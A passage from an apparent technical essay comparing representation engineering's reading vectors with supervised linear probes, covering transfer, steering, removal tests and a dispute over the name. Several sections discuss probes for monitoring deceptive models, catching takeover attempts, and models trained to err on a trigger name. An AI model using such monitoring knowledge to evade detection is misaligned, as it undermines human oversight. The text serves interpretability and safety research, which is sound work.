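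If the training data contain only statements without "not", the difference of means is (2, 3), which classifies all of those statements correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. With equal, uncorrelated noise, logistic regression would find the same direction. If the training data contain both forms equally often, the second entry averages to zero and the difference of means becomes (2, 0), which classifies all statements correctly.

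More varied training data doesn't help PCA in this example. When each pair has one true and one false statement of the same form, the squared difference is 4 in the first entry and 9 in the second, so PCA returns (0, 1), which still misclassifies every negated statement. The poor transfer here comes from narrow training data, and a supervised method can use broader data to correct it.

Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested a harder kind of transfer in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for directions that still tracked the correct answer. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in its training data. A supervised probe therefore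 generalised well in a test designed to separate what a model knows from what it outputs, though it used contrast pairs, as LAT does.

### Transfer between programming benchmarks

Ribeiro and colleagues' study of code correctness allows a more direct comparison, because they fitted the difference of means and PCA to the same pairs and then changed the source of the pairs. Each pair contained a correct program and a failed attempt at the same task. The test was to pick the correct program from four candidates, so chance is 25%. In distribution, they fitted on a tenth of the tasks (about 114 for BigCodeBench and 16 for HumanEval) and chose the layer on another tenth. Out of distribution, the pairs came from MBPP+, another set of programming problems, or from tasks written by a language model.

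The accuracies below are percentages averaged over four models and all combinations of template and token. The PCA figures are calculated from the published averages for both formulas combined and are accurate to about one percentage point.

| Source of the pairs | BigCodeBench: difference of means | BigCodeBench: PCA | HumanEval: difference of means | HumanEval: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 56.7 | 47 | 52.8 | 47 |
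| MBPP+ | 35.2 | 35 | 44.4 | 42 |
| Synthetic tasks | 21.5 | 22 | 42.6 | 41 |

The difference of means is more accurate than PCA on the original data, but it loses more accuracy when the data change, roughly as we would expect from Zou's claim. On new data the two formulas are about equally accurate, and on BigCodeBench with synthetic tasks both are slightly below chance.

With LAT's usual set-up (the concept template and the last token), there is no consistent evidence that PCA transfers better than the difference of means. When both were fitted on MBPP+ and tested on BigCodeBench, PCA averaged 50.8% for the Mistral, Qwen and OpenCoder models, compared with 48.0% for the difference of means. Nearly all of that small advantage came from OpenCoder, and the standard deviations across test rounds were as high as 12 points. On HumanEval, PCA averaged 33.0% for the same models, compared with 44.4%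 for the difference of means.

The template didn't consistently improve accuracy. When the difference of means was fitted on MBPP+ and read at the last token, its accuracy on HumanEval averaged 68.4% across the same three models without a template and 44.4% with the concept template. The best in-distribution setting on BigCodeBench also used no template. It averaged the activations over the program and scored between 71% and 77%.

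This study didn't include a trained classifier, so it tests the effect of using labels in fitting, not the effect of using logistic regression. Both formulas also had the advantage of pairs known to contain one correct and one incorrect program, which LAT's random pairs don't guarantee.

### Closer pairs and broader pairs

Ribeiro and colleagues also made more closely matched pairs by adding a single bug to a correct program. On BigCodeBench, the difference of means separated new pairs of this kind with 83.3% accuracy, but picked the correct program from independently written candidates only 19.6% of the time. PCA scored 81.4% and 20.0%. On HumanEval, the difference of means scored 47.6% on the candidates, about 5 points below the direction computed from ordinary failed attempts.

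Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, so picking the wrong layer caused part of the failure, but most of it remained. Comparing a program with a damaged copy of itself is evidently a different task from judging programs that use different algorithms. Closely matched pairs remove noise from the fit, but they can also remove variation that is present in the data the direction is later used on.

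One way around this is to generate broad sets of pairs. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they generated 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres, and took the difference of means. To test transfer, they left out all stories in one language, in one genre, or from one of the two story-writing models, then classified those stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case.

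The directions read concepts well even when computed from few examples. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, although two directions from separate sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about 0.62 to 0.69 with the direction that unlimited stories would give. With 128 stories per side, the median AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997, and the cosine between separate directions was 0.91 to 0.93.

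These tests are easier than transfer to natural text because every story followed the same kind of instructions. For natural conversations and web pages, Scherbakov and colleagues checked only the passages with the most extreme scores. Another language model confirmed at least one example of every concept pair, but that doesn't give an error rate. They also didn't fit PCA or a trained classifier to the stories. But their method makes avoiding labels less useful in practice, because the instruction to write about one side of a concept supplies the label, and the stories for each concept pair cost only about $0.48 to generate.

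## Whether the direction also steers the model

A probe can accurately detect a concept from activations that don't affect the model's output. Zou and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as evidence of correlation only, and recommend further tests. A researcher can add or subtract the direction to see whether the output changes, project it out to see what the model can no longer do, or restore it after removal to see whether the lost ability returns. Their own experiments mostly cover reading and steering.

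These tests are the strongest evidence that LAT differs from probing in more than name. On the utility task, Zou and colleagues report that steering with the PCA direction changes what the model writes, while steering with the weights of a logistic regression has almost no effect.

### Five directions for utility

For the steering test, Zou and colleagues took 250 scenarios from the utility test set and cut each off midway. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B generated 40 more tokens for each, once with the direction added to its activations and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier scored both continuations, and they counted a success when adding the direction gave the more positive text. For the removal test, they projected the direction out, which replaces an activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v* for a direction *v* of length 1, and measured the drop in accuracy.

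Logistic regression read utility most accurately of the five formulas, but strengthening or suppressing its direction had little or no effect on the model. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" read and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA and k-means had clear effects in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

Labels can't explain this pattern, because logistic regression and the difference of means both use a label for every example. Logistic regression, the usual probe, gave a direction that hardly steers the model, but subtracting the two class averages of the same labelled data gave the best direction in the experiment, ahead of LAT's default.

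The steering test is also lenient. It records only which of two texts is more positive, so a barely noticeable change counts as much as a large one, and a direction with no effect would succeed about half the time. Because the test uses sentiment as a stand-in for utility, a direction that made the writing more cheerful without changing how pleasant the events are could pass.

Zou and colleagues tried to make models answer TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. Adding the reading vector helped only moderately, raising accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13B model. Their "contrast vector" raised it to 47.9% and 54.0%. To compute this vector, they run each input once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then subtract the activations. This produces a new vector for every input and takes more than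 three times as much compute. The largest gains therefore don't come from the fixed direction that LAT uses for reading.

### A second experiment on the same data

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* describes a related experiment from 2023 on the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, supervised the project. The researchers found directions with half of about 13,700 training examples and tested them on about 4,800 others, using a happiness template much like LAT's. Logistic regression ordered about 83% of the test pairs correctly. The Love-minus-Hate direction, which requires no training data, reached about 78%, and random directions reached about 60%.

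Random directions with random signs would average exactly 50%, since every direction has an opposite that makes the reverse predictions. The researchers chose each sign so that the direction pointed towards higher utility, but on 4,800 pairs this would add only about half a percentage point to an uninformative direction's score. The rest of the gap suggests that pleasantness affects the activations so strongly that many directions pick up some of it. That makes 78% for Love-minus-Hate less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 50%.

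To test steering, the researchers had the model continue the first part of 500 scenarios. They gave all the directions the same length at each layer, so differences in length can't explain the results. A sentiment classifier again scored the continuations. Most directions steered the model, with the largest effects in the middle layers. The logistic regression direction did significantly worse than the others in later layers. This is a narrower failure than the one Zou and colleagues describe.

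At layer 15, the logistic regression direction also had low cosine similarity with all the others, which were similar to one another. The researchers suggest that it relies on spurious correlations that help classification but don't affect the output. Even without spurious correlations, weights that cancel noise, as in the two-entry example, would produce a direction that classifies well but steers poorly.

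In a strict test of removal, the researchers projected out a direction, then trained a new linear classifier on the other half of the training data to see whether it could still detect utility. Removing the difference of means or the first component of the pair differences eliminated most of the information about utility. Removing the logistic regression or Love-minus-Hate direction made no visible difference. Removing the direction found by k-means or by PCA on single scenarios lowered the new classifier's accuracy on test data but not on its training data, and the researchers judged both methods poor at removal.

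This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who report that PCA and k-means had a significant effect in all three tests. The conflict probably comes from how removal was tested. Zou and colleagues describe only a drop in accuracy after projection, and by that standard PCA and k-means would have had some success in the smaller model too. The stricter test measures whether a new classifier can recover the information that remains.

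In the two-entry example, one can calculate how much a new classifier would recover after each removal.

| Direction removed | Accuracy of that direction | Accuracy of the best new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84% | 50% |
| PCA, one scenario of each class, noise correlated at 0.9 | 83% | 52% |
| Classifier, *S*⁻¹*d* | 95% | 68% |
| PCA, random pairs or single activations | 75% | 80% |

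Removing *d* makes the two class averages identical, so every linear score then has the same average for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios. Removing PCA's direction for single activations, (1, 0.55), leaves the direction (0.55, −1), which happens to read pleasantness better than the removed direction. Only one direction is left here because the activations have two entries, but when they have thousands, many of the remaining directions can still encode the concept. This fits the finding that removing the logistic regression direction made no difference.

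In the real model, the new classifier's accuracy stayed above 50% even after the researchers removed the difference of means. They had estimated that difference on one half of the data and trained the new classifier on the other, so the estimate didn't perfectly match the difference in the training half. When they used the same half for both, accuracy fell to about 50%.

### Classifier weights and the difference of means

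Other experiments on truth also compare these two formulas. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B through its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained a probe on every head to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe classified 83.3% of validation answers correctly. They selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' activations towards "true" at every token the model wrote.

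They tried two directions for the shift, the probe's weights and the difference of means, both computed from the same labels. They tuned the strength for each and measured a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, which penalises a model that answers "I have no comment" to everything. The score was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with random directions. The probe's weights raised it to 34.8% and the difference of means to 42.3%. The difference of means also tolerated a stronger shift, although it changed the model's ordinary next-word predictions more.

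Marks and Tegmark tested whether a direction could make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true. To find the relevant activations, they copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement and checked whether the answer changed. One influential group was at the end of the statement, including the punctuation, so they added or subtracted truth directions there. They tested statements about Spanish vocabulary, using directions derived from statements about other subjects, such as the locations of cities.

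Each intervention's score ranges from 0, for no effect, to 1, for making the model as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one. When the aim was to make false statements seem true in the 13B model, directions from city statements scored 0.13 with logistic regression and 0.77 with the difference of means, although the two probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the difference of means had almost no advantage.

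Step length may account for part of the gap in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that one step moves the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. If the classifier's direction has cosine *c* with *d*, this step moves the activation only *c*² times as far along *d* as the difference of means does. In the two-entry example, *c*² is 0.61. For the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker measured in larger models, it would be between 0.06 and 0.21. Step length can't explain the whole gap, though, because Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each direction and still found a large gap.

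Mallen and Belrose used a different intervention in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They reflected each activation so that its score along the probe's direction was the same distance from the average, but on the opposite side. The difference of means again had the largest effect on the models' answers. However, its effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where it could be used to read the correct answer most robustly, so the best layer for reading may be a poor one for steering.

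### PCA compared with both

These truth experiments didn't include PCA. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared PCA with the other two formulas on seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each contrast pair was the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the answer that didn't. They fitted all the vectors at the same layer of Llama-7B-Chat and chose each vector's strength on separate validation questions.

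Wu and colleagues also tested steering in AxBench, their benchmark of 500 concepts. They added a concept's direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

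The table compares the three formulas. The figures for Li and colleagues are gains over the unsteered model, in percentage points. For Marks and Tegmark, they are averages over both directions of steering and four sets of true and false statements. For Im and Li, they are how much the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour differs between steering up and steering down, in percentage points.

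| Experiment | Difference of means | Classifier weights | PCA on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, truthful and informative answers | 11.8 | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Marks and Tegmark, 13B model | 0.72 | 0.24 | Not tested |
| Marks and Tegmark, 70B model | 0.83 | 0.79 | Not tested |
| Im and Li, seven behaviours | 48.5 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, 500 concepts, scale of 0 to 2 | 0.239 | 0.098 | 0.127 |

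The difference of means ranks first in every row, while classifier weights beat PCA in some rows and trail it in others. Both the difference of means and logistic regression use labels, but the difference of means steers better. Whether a direction steers therefore depends more on the formula used to compute it than on whether the researcher used labels.

Im and Li's low figure for PCA may be due to a departure from LAT. They subtract the negative from the positive in every pair without alternating the signs, and standard PCA needs alternating signs to find the mean difference. They also write that PCA has no defined answer if all the differences are identical, but this problem disappears when the signs alternate. In their corrigibility plots, the two classes differ along a direction almost perpendicular to PCA's vector, which fits this explanation. The poor result is good evidence against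 PCA as they applied it, but weak evidence against the reading vector as Zou and colleagues define it.

They also prove that the mean of the differences is the optimal steering vector, meaning that it minimises the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The mean of any set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so the proof shows only that this vector matches the activations best, not that it changes the model's behaviour most.

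Classifier weights did better when Im and Li let the model write freely and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Switching from subtracting to adding the vector raised the rating by an average of 1.65 points for classifier weights and 1.09 for the difference of means, while PCA had no effect on average. The classifier's lead came from corrigibility, where its vector raised the rating by 7.58 points and the difference of means raised it by 2.28. Without that behaviour, the difference of means was slightly ahead. The corrigibility result still disproves the claim that classifier weights never steer the model.

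On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, steering with the difference of means lowered that answer's probability by an average of 27 points, while steering with classifier weights raised it by 8 points. The difference of means still did better overall because it helped so much on the remaining questions.

### Steering compared with prompting

In AxBench, all three formulas scored far below a prompt asking for the concept, which was written by a language model and scored 0.894. Methods that fine-tune the model scored between 0.615 and 0.741. LAT scored 0.127 and the probe 0.098, a tiny difference by comparison. AxBench's steering test, like its reading test, doesn't include LAT with a template or with designed contrast pairs.

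Li and colleagues found a smaller gap on TruthfulQA. When they could use only 5% of the questions, putting solved examples in the prompt gave 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering. Combining the two gave 51.4%. But Zou and colleagues report that asking their models to be more truthful did not improve accuracy on the same benchmark. Steering may therefore help when a model doesn't respond well to an instruction, or when combined with a good prompt.

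One method in AxBench, Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, did well at both reading and steering with a single direction. It uses labelled examples to train the direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce the desired responses. Its average AUROC for detection was 0.938, about the same as the probe's, and its steering score was 0.543, more than five times the probe's. A supervised method can evidently produce a direction that steers if it is trained partly to steer.

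### Interventions in earlier probing research

Researchers were already using probe directions to study a network's behaviour in 2018, when Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random images. They then calculated how a small step along the classifier's direction would change the network's output for a category such as "zebra". This measures how sensitive the output is to the concept, which the classifier's accuracy alone can't do.

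Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues described in 2021, removes information instead. Zou and colleagues cite it as a case where projecting out supervised probes' directions reduced performance on selected tasks. Removing several directions can eliminate information that remains after removing one. In the two-entry example, a classifier trained after the first removal would find the only direction left, and removing that one too would leave nothing to read.

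Li and colleagues also combined the two traditions. They used supervised probes to choose which 48 heads to steer, and their best steering direction was the difference of means. Adding or removing a direction is therefore not specific to representation engineering, but Zou and colleagues made it a standard part of evaluating a reading method. Many probing studies omit this step.

### Does steering make a reading more trustworthy?

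These directions are often used only for monitoring, such as checking whether a model is being deceptive. Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method deserves more trust if its directions also control the model, because control is causal evidence. Mallen and Belrose give a similar reason for their interventions, citing earlier work suggesting that predictors based on the causes of an outcome are more likely to keep working when the data change.

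In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, Greenblatt doubts that the ability to steer matters much for monitoring. He guesses that it makes a classifier moderately better at most, and perhaps no better. He points out that Zou and colleagues don't show a case where an ordinary probe reads a concept badly and their method clearly reads it well. He recommends that researchers who want to control a model compare steering with fine-tuning, which AxBench later did for its 500 concepts.

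The experiments so far mostly support Greenblatt. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on a 13B model, the difference of means steered about three times as strongly as logistic regression, but the two generalised to new statements about equally well. Mallen and Belrose found that logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered the correct answer best when the context changed, although the difference of means had more influence on the output. In AxBench, LAT steered slightly better than the probe but was far worse at detecting concepts.

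A direction can also steer the model well but detect the concept poorly. In the earlier example of instructed deception, adding the difference of means strengthens the plan to deceive, so the model should deceive more. But the direction also tracks the wording of the instruction, which makes it worse at detecting uninstructed deception. The steering test shows that the direction contains something that affects the output, but it doesn't rule out other content.

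Marks and Tegmark observed something similar in a real model. They computed the difference of means between texts with a likely last word and texts with an unlikely one, none of which had a truth value. As a probe for truth, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet when they used it to steer the 13B model on Spanish statements, it scored 0.70 for making false statements seem true and 0.54 for the reverse. They suggest that it worked because truth and probability are strongly correlated in these statements (*r* = 0.95). Someone who tested the direction only by steering on them could have mistaken it for a truth direction.

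Greenblatt adds that, for honesty, reading and steering may involve different properties. A direction might detect that the text already contains a lie. Adding that direction could make the model act as if it had already lied, which may well lead it to lie again. Neither effect shows that the direction detects a lie the model is about to tell.

A failed steering test is also hard to interpret. The direction might track only punctuation, but the logistic regression that read utility best would fail the test too. When labelled examples from the intended setting are available, testing the reading on them is more direct. Steering is more useful as a check when nobody can supply those labels, because people only have to judge what the model writes.

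## The neuroscience framing and the question of the name

Neuroscientists have long stimulated or removed parts of the brain to see what changes, and Zou and colleagues describe their steering and removal tests in those terms. They name linear artificial tomography after a kind of medical imaging, call a run of the method a scan, and call the model's activations neural activity. Their theoretical reason for this vocabulary comes from a 2021 article in which Barack and Krakauer distinguish two views of how brains produce thought.

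### Two views of cognition

The Sherringtonian view takes its name from Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between nerve cells. Its supporters want to explain thinking the same way. In a well-known experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together, and indicates their direction with its eyes. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in visual area MT respond to the motion and pass signals to neurons in area LIP. The LIP neurons add up the evidence, and the monkey moves its eyes once the total reaches a threshold. This account explains the decision by describing which neurons connect to which and what each one does with its input.

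The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network can compute through the joint activity of many units. It treats the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space, much as an activation is a point in a space with one axis per entry. The point moves as the monkey decides. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, one direction of movement reflects the choice and another reflects the strength of the motion the monkey sees. On this view, the path of the point explains the decision, and a different sample of neurons from the same population would give much the same path.

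Both views accept that single neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which should come first in an explanation. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view. One of their arguments is that the brain would need an enormous number of circuits if every meaning needed its own circuit for every movement. Waving for help and waving hello, for example, would need separate circuits even though the movement is the same.

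### A contrast with circuits

Zou and colleagues use the two views to distinguish representation engineering from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into circuits of connected neurons or features. They consider mechanistic interpretability Sherringtonian and their own work Hopfieldian. They object that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. They also point out that some networks still work surprisingly well after researchers delete whole layers, which they call incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But a network with backup circuits could also survive the loss of a layer, which weakens the second objection.

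In an appendix, *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* argues that representation engineering is no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry. In his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Andy Zou uses the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, so physicists can predict its state without tracking the particles. He hopes to find similarly general rules for neural networks. Neither a reading vector nor a probe's direction is such a rule yet, because each gives a score for one concept but no equation that relates the score to anything else.

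None of this distinguishes LAT from probing. Zou and colleagues don't mention probes in their introduction, where they present the two views, or in the appendix that compares the two approaches. They discuss probes elsewhere in the paper, as a common tool for locating concepts, and say that their methods build on that line of work. In his talk, Zou defines the "engineering" in representation engineering as "reading, probing, and control".

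In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, Greenblatt objects that the blog post he is answering compared the method with a search for individual neurons with particular properties, an approach he thinks probably works poorly. He thinks the natural comparison is a linear classifier trained on the activations. Such probes had been reading whole populations of neurons for years, so the method seems newer when compared with a search for single neurons than when compared with a probe.

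### Classifiers in brain research

Zou and colleagues write that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". If the view is about reading patterns across a population, this is wrong, because a linear probe also reads the whole activation.

Neuroscientists who take the Hopfieldian view also train classifiers with labels. In one of the view's main examples, monkeys saw two images in sequence and later had to recognise the sequence or pick out the two images in order. Researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, trained classifiers on the recordings to divide the task conditions into two groups, and counted how many such divisions a classifier could learn. The logarithm of this count is an estimate of the number of independent ways the population's activity varies. The estimate was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the activity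 distinguished fewer of the conditions.

Neuroscientists call such methods decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). *Decoding the Brain* illustrates MVPA with an imaginary experiment to find out whether two gratings with different orientations produce different patterns of brain activity. People look at the gratings while a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in their brains. As *Canonical template tracking* explains, the analysis treats each pattern as a point in a high-dimensional space, with one axis for each small volume of brain or each sensor. A classifier learns a boundary between the conditions, and researchers test it on new patterns. *The neural decoding toolbox* describes the same procedure for the firing rates of neurons, where the classifier's accuracy indicates how much information a brain region holds about the stimulus. The supervised probe for utility is this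 procedure with the entries of an activation as the axes and pleasant and unpleasant scenarios as the two conditions.

*What Makes a Pattern?* (Kragel, Carter and Huettel, 2012) reviewed published MVPA studies and found that most used linear classifiers. Its simulations showed that non-linear classifiers can detect interactions within a brain region that linear ones miss. LAT and linear probes have the same limitation. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two entries is 1, and absent when both are 0 or both are 1. Both classes then average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero, and no threshold along any direction separates the classes.

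*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing back to neuroscience. It cites brain-decoding studies from 2003, 2005 and 2008, and several groups that applied the idea to artificial networks in 2016. Machine learning therefore already had a tool for reading populations of neurons, taken from the same field as Zou and colleagues' analogy.

Their claim is easier to defend if it means that no research programme in machine learning had put representations first. But the Hopfieldian view, as Barack and Krakauer describe it, requires more than LAT provides. A representation in their sense must be about something, be capable of being right or wrong, and be able to occur without its usual cause. A representation of an aeroplane, for example, should be active when someone plans a trip with no aeroplane in sight. The brain must also use the representation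 to produce behaviour, and a full explanation has to describe how the representation changes from one step to the next. Accurate reading shows that activations track a concept, and steering can show that the model uses something along the direction. Neither describes the steps in between, whether the direction comes from LAT or from a probe.

### Decoders and encoders

Ivanova and colleagues define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of features defined independently of the system. Nearly all probes of artificial networks are decoders, which predict the features from the activations. Neuroscientists also use encoders, which predict the activations from the features. A decoder shows whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, ignoring whatever else varies in them, while an encoder shows how much of the variation in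 the activations the feature explains.

Logistic regression is a decoder, while the difference of means is the direction of the best linear encoder, as measured by squared error. Let *y* be 1 for a pleasant scenario and 0 for an unpleasant one. A linear encoder predicts the activation as *a* + *yb*, where *a* and *b* are vectors. The squared error is smallest when the prediction for each class is that class's average activation, so *a* = *μ*₀ and *b* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ = *d*. Both methods count as probes under Ivanova and colleagues' definition, but PCA on randomly paired scenarios doesn't, because it computes its direction without labels.

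In the earlier two-entry example, pleasantness explains half the variance of the first entry and none of the variance of the second, which amounts to a third of the total variance, yet the best decoder is still right 95% of the time. So a concept can be easy to read even when most of the variation in the activations comes from something else.

Neuroscientists also have an argument for keeping a decoder simple. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, although the retina doesn't recognise objects. Many neuroscientists therefore allow only linear decoders, to imitate what the next brain region could read out. Ivanova and colleagues caution that most transformations between the layers of a language model are non-linear, so a linear probe doesn't faithfully imitate the next layer. LAT has the same problem, because it also reads a concept from a single direction.

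### What the framing adds

The neuroscience framing still encourages useful habits. A probing study often starts with a dataset that somebody else has labelled, whereas Zou and colleagues start by designing an experiment, such as the opposed instructions for honesty. This focus on stimuli seems justified, since the choice of instructions mattered so much for Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes. Those probes were supervised, so a researcher can adopt the experimental design without adopting LAT.

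The framing also makes causal tests a standard check. Zou and colleagues compare removing a direction to a lesion study, in which researchers examine what a damaged brain can no longer do. They compare restoring the direction to a rescue experiment in genetics, which tests whether something is enough to bring back a lost ability. Ivanova and colleagues had already recommended using probes to guide such interventions, citing amnesic probing, which removes the patterns a probe identifies, and a 2018 study that altered them instead.

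They also explain a limit of lesion tests. If a researcher removes information about parts of speech from an early layer, the model may do worse even if it processes parts of speech several layers later. The test shows that the model depends on the information, but not which layers use it. The same limit applies to removing a direction found with LAT.

A third contribution is the choice of concepts. The probing research that Ivanova and colleagues discuss is largely about language, such as syntax and parts of speech. Zou and colleagues applied one procedure to subjects including honesty, power-seeking, emotion, harmfulness, bias and memorised text, which made it easier to see how reading activations might help with AI safety. But this was a choice of subject, and Azaria and Mitchell had already trained classifiers on a language model's activations to detect whether statements were true.

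The comparison with the brain can also mislead. In his talk, Zou describes stimulating the "areas" of a model responsible for honest behaviour. A reading vector usually has a non-zero weight for every entry of the activation, so it doesn't pick out an area. Zou and colleagues' LAT scan is a grid of layers by tokens, coloured by the score at each position. Supervised probes, one for each layer, could produce the same kind of picture.

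Bartoszcze and colleagues take the comparison further in their survey, writing that representations determine whether a model merely encodes information, like a "stochastic parrot", or operates like a human brain. LAT and probing can't distinguish these cases, because either method could detect a concept in a model that merely encodes it.

### The exchange over the name

The dispute over the name came up in an online discussion about using probes to catch AI systems that try to take over. One participant wrote that LAT was just regular probe training with a dataset of positive and negative pairs and a slightly fancier loss. This critic thought LAT might work better in practice, but only because it picks better directions when several fit the data. Any argument against monitoring a model with probes would then mostly apply to LAT as well. The critic also thought that pairs would be awkward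 to write for concepts such as takeover and theft, and preferred the term "probes" even for those produced by LAT.

The remark about the loss is right in one sense, because PCA can be described as minimising a loss, the squared distance between the data points and a line through their centre. But this loss contains no labels, whereas a supervised probe's loss measures how badly the probe predicts them. This difference is larger than "slightly fancier" suggests, though it applies only to the PCA version of LAT.

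Andy Zou, who had no account on the site, replied through another participant. He agreed that probes are a technique within representation reading, which is part of representation engineering, but thought that equating LAT with regular probing might oversimplify. He gave three reasons: in many settings LAT uses PCA without labels; regular probing often generalises poorly and is ineffective for controlling a model; and LAT owes part of its success to careful design of the task and careful choice of where to read activations.

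The critic asked whether LAT is a kind of probing, and Zou answered that probing is a kind of representation reading, so they were partly addressing different questions. Both claims can be true if "probing" covers any way of fitting a simple reader to activations. Zou's first reason identifies a real difference in the formula. The evidence on generalisation is mixed at best, and the point about control holds for many logistic regressions but not for the difference of means. Zou's third reason describes good practice that someone training a probe could also follow.

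A reply to Zou made a similar point about control. It argued that monitoring depends mostly on correlation, and that LAT does worse there than a regular probe on familiar data and has no clear advantage on new data. If a causal direction does generalise better, the difference of means, which a regular probe approaches under a heavy penalty, is a better choice than LAT. The reply granted that doing without labels is interesting when clean pairs are available and labels are hard to get, but said this was unlikely for takeover attempts.

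One participant agreed that the terms "RepE" and "LAT" might be unhelpful and proposed "unsupervised probing" as a plainer name. The name describes PCA on randomly paired scenarios well. It fits less well when the researcher tells the model to be honest or dishonest, because the instruction works as a label. It doesn't fit at all when the third step of LAT is a logistic regression. It also leaves out the template, which matters more for some concepts than the choice of formula. An unsupervised probe would be a contradiction under Ivanova and colleagues' definition, although Belinkov's broader definition allows it.

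### Greenblatt's list of contributions

Greenblatt's main criticism is that the paper doesn't show that its method adds much to linear probes. He was also confused that the paper counts logistic regression as a version of LAT in its comparison on the utility task. If LAT includes the probe it is supposed to improve on, a good result for the probe also counts as a good result for LAT.

He nevertheless lists three main contributions:

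- The paper clearly presents a framework for using simple classifiers to detect things that matter for safety, such as text about seeking power.
- It combines a classifier and a way of controlling the model in one method, and discusses how each can be used to check the other.
- It shows, in more cases than earlier work had, that labels are sometimes unnecessary.

None of these is a new formula for finding a direction. Greenblatt also thinks the method may need less data than earlier ways of controlling a model, and perhaps less for training a classifier, but he isn't sure how much that matters. He says the framing may improve on existing work and that high-level methods of this kind could be highly useful. He disputes how much the experiments add, so he can accept much of the research programme while rejecting the claim that its reading method is a large advance.

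### How later work uses the terms

Bartoszcze and colleagues introduce representation engineering as different from probing and several other ways of explaining language models, but later count probing, like LAT, as a kind of representation reading. They also group steering vectors by formula, placing the difference of means, PCA and the classifier-based method of Li and colleagues together as "linear contrastive steering vectors". In this grouping, a supervised probe is one step in a method of representation engineering.

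The word "supervised" is also used confusingly. In their section on probes, Bartoszcze and colleagues describe contrast-consistent search as supervised learning on labelled datasets, although Burns and colleagues designed it to work without labels.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and defines representation engineering differently, as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour. Finding the representation is only the first step, and the paper sorts methods for doing so into three families: reading activations from inputs related to the concept, optimising activations to produce desired outputs, and learning features without supervision before looking for one that matches the concept. LAT belongs to the first family, even when it uses PCA,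 because the researcher chooses inputs for a particular concept from the start. A supervised probe trained on labelled texts also belongs there.

This definition of representation engineering excludes using LAT only to monitor a model, but includes adding a logistic regression's weights to the activations. Zou and colleagues would count both. Wehner and colleagues prefer the name "representation engineering" to "activation engineering" or "activation steering", which other researchers use, because some methods change the model's weights instead of its activations. That reason is unrelated to how a method finds the direction.

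Researchers still use the older word "probe" for directions that read representations. Anthropic's "defection probes" of 2024 and the "training-free" probe in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) are both differences of means. The word describes what the direction is for, so a reader has to check the method to learn how the researchers computed it.
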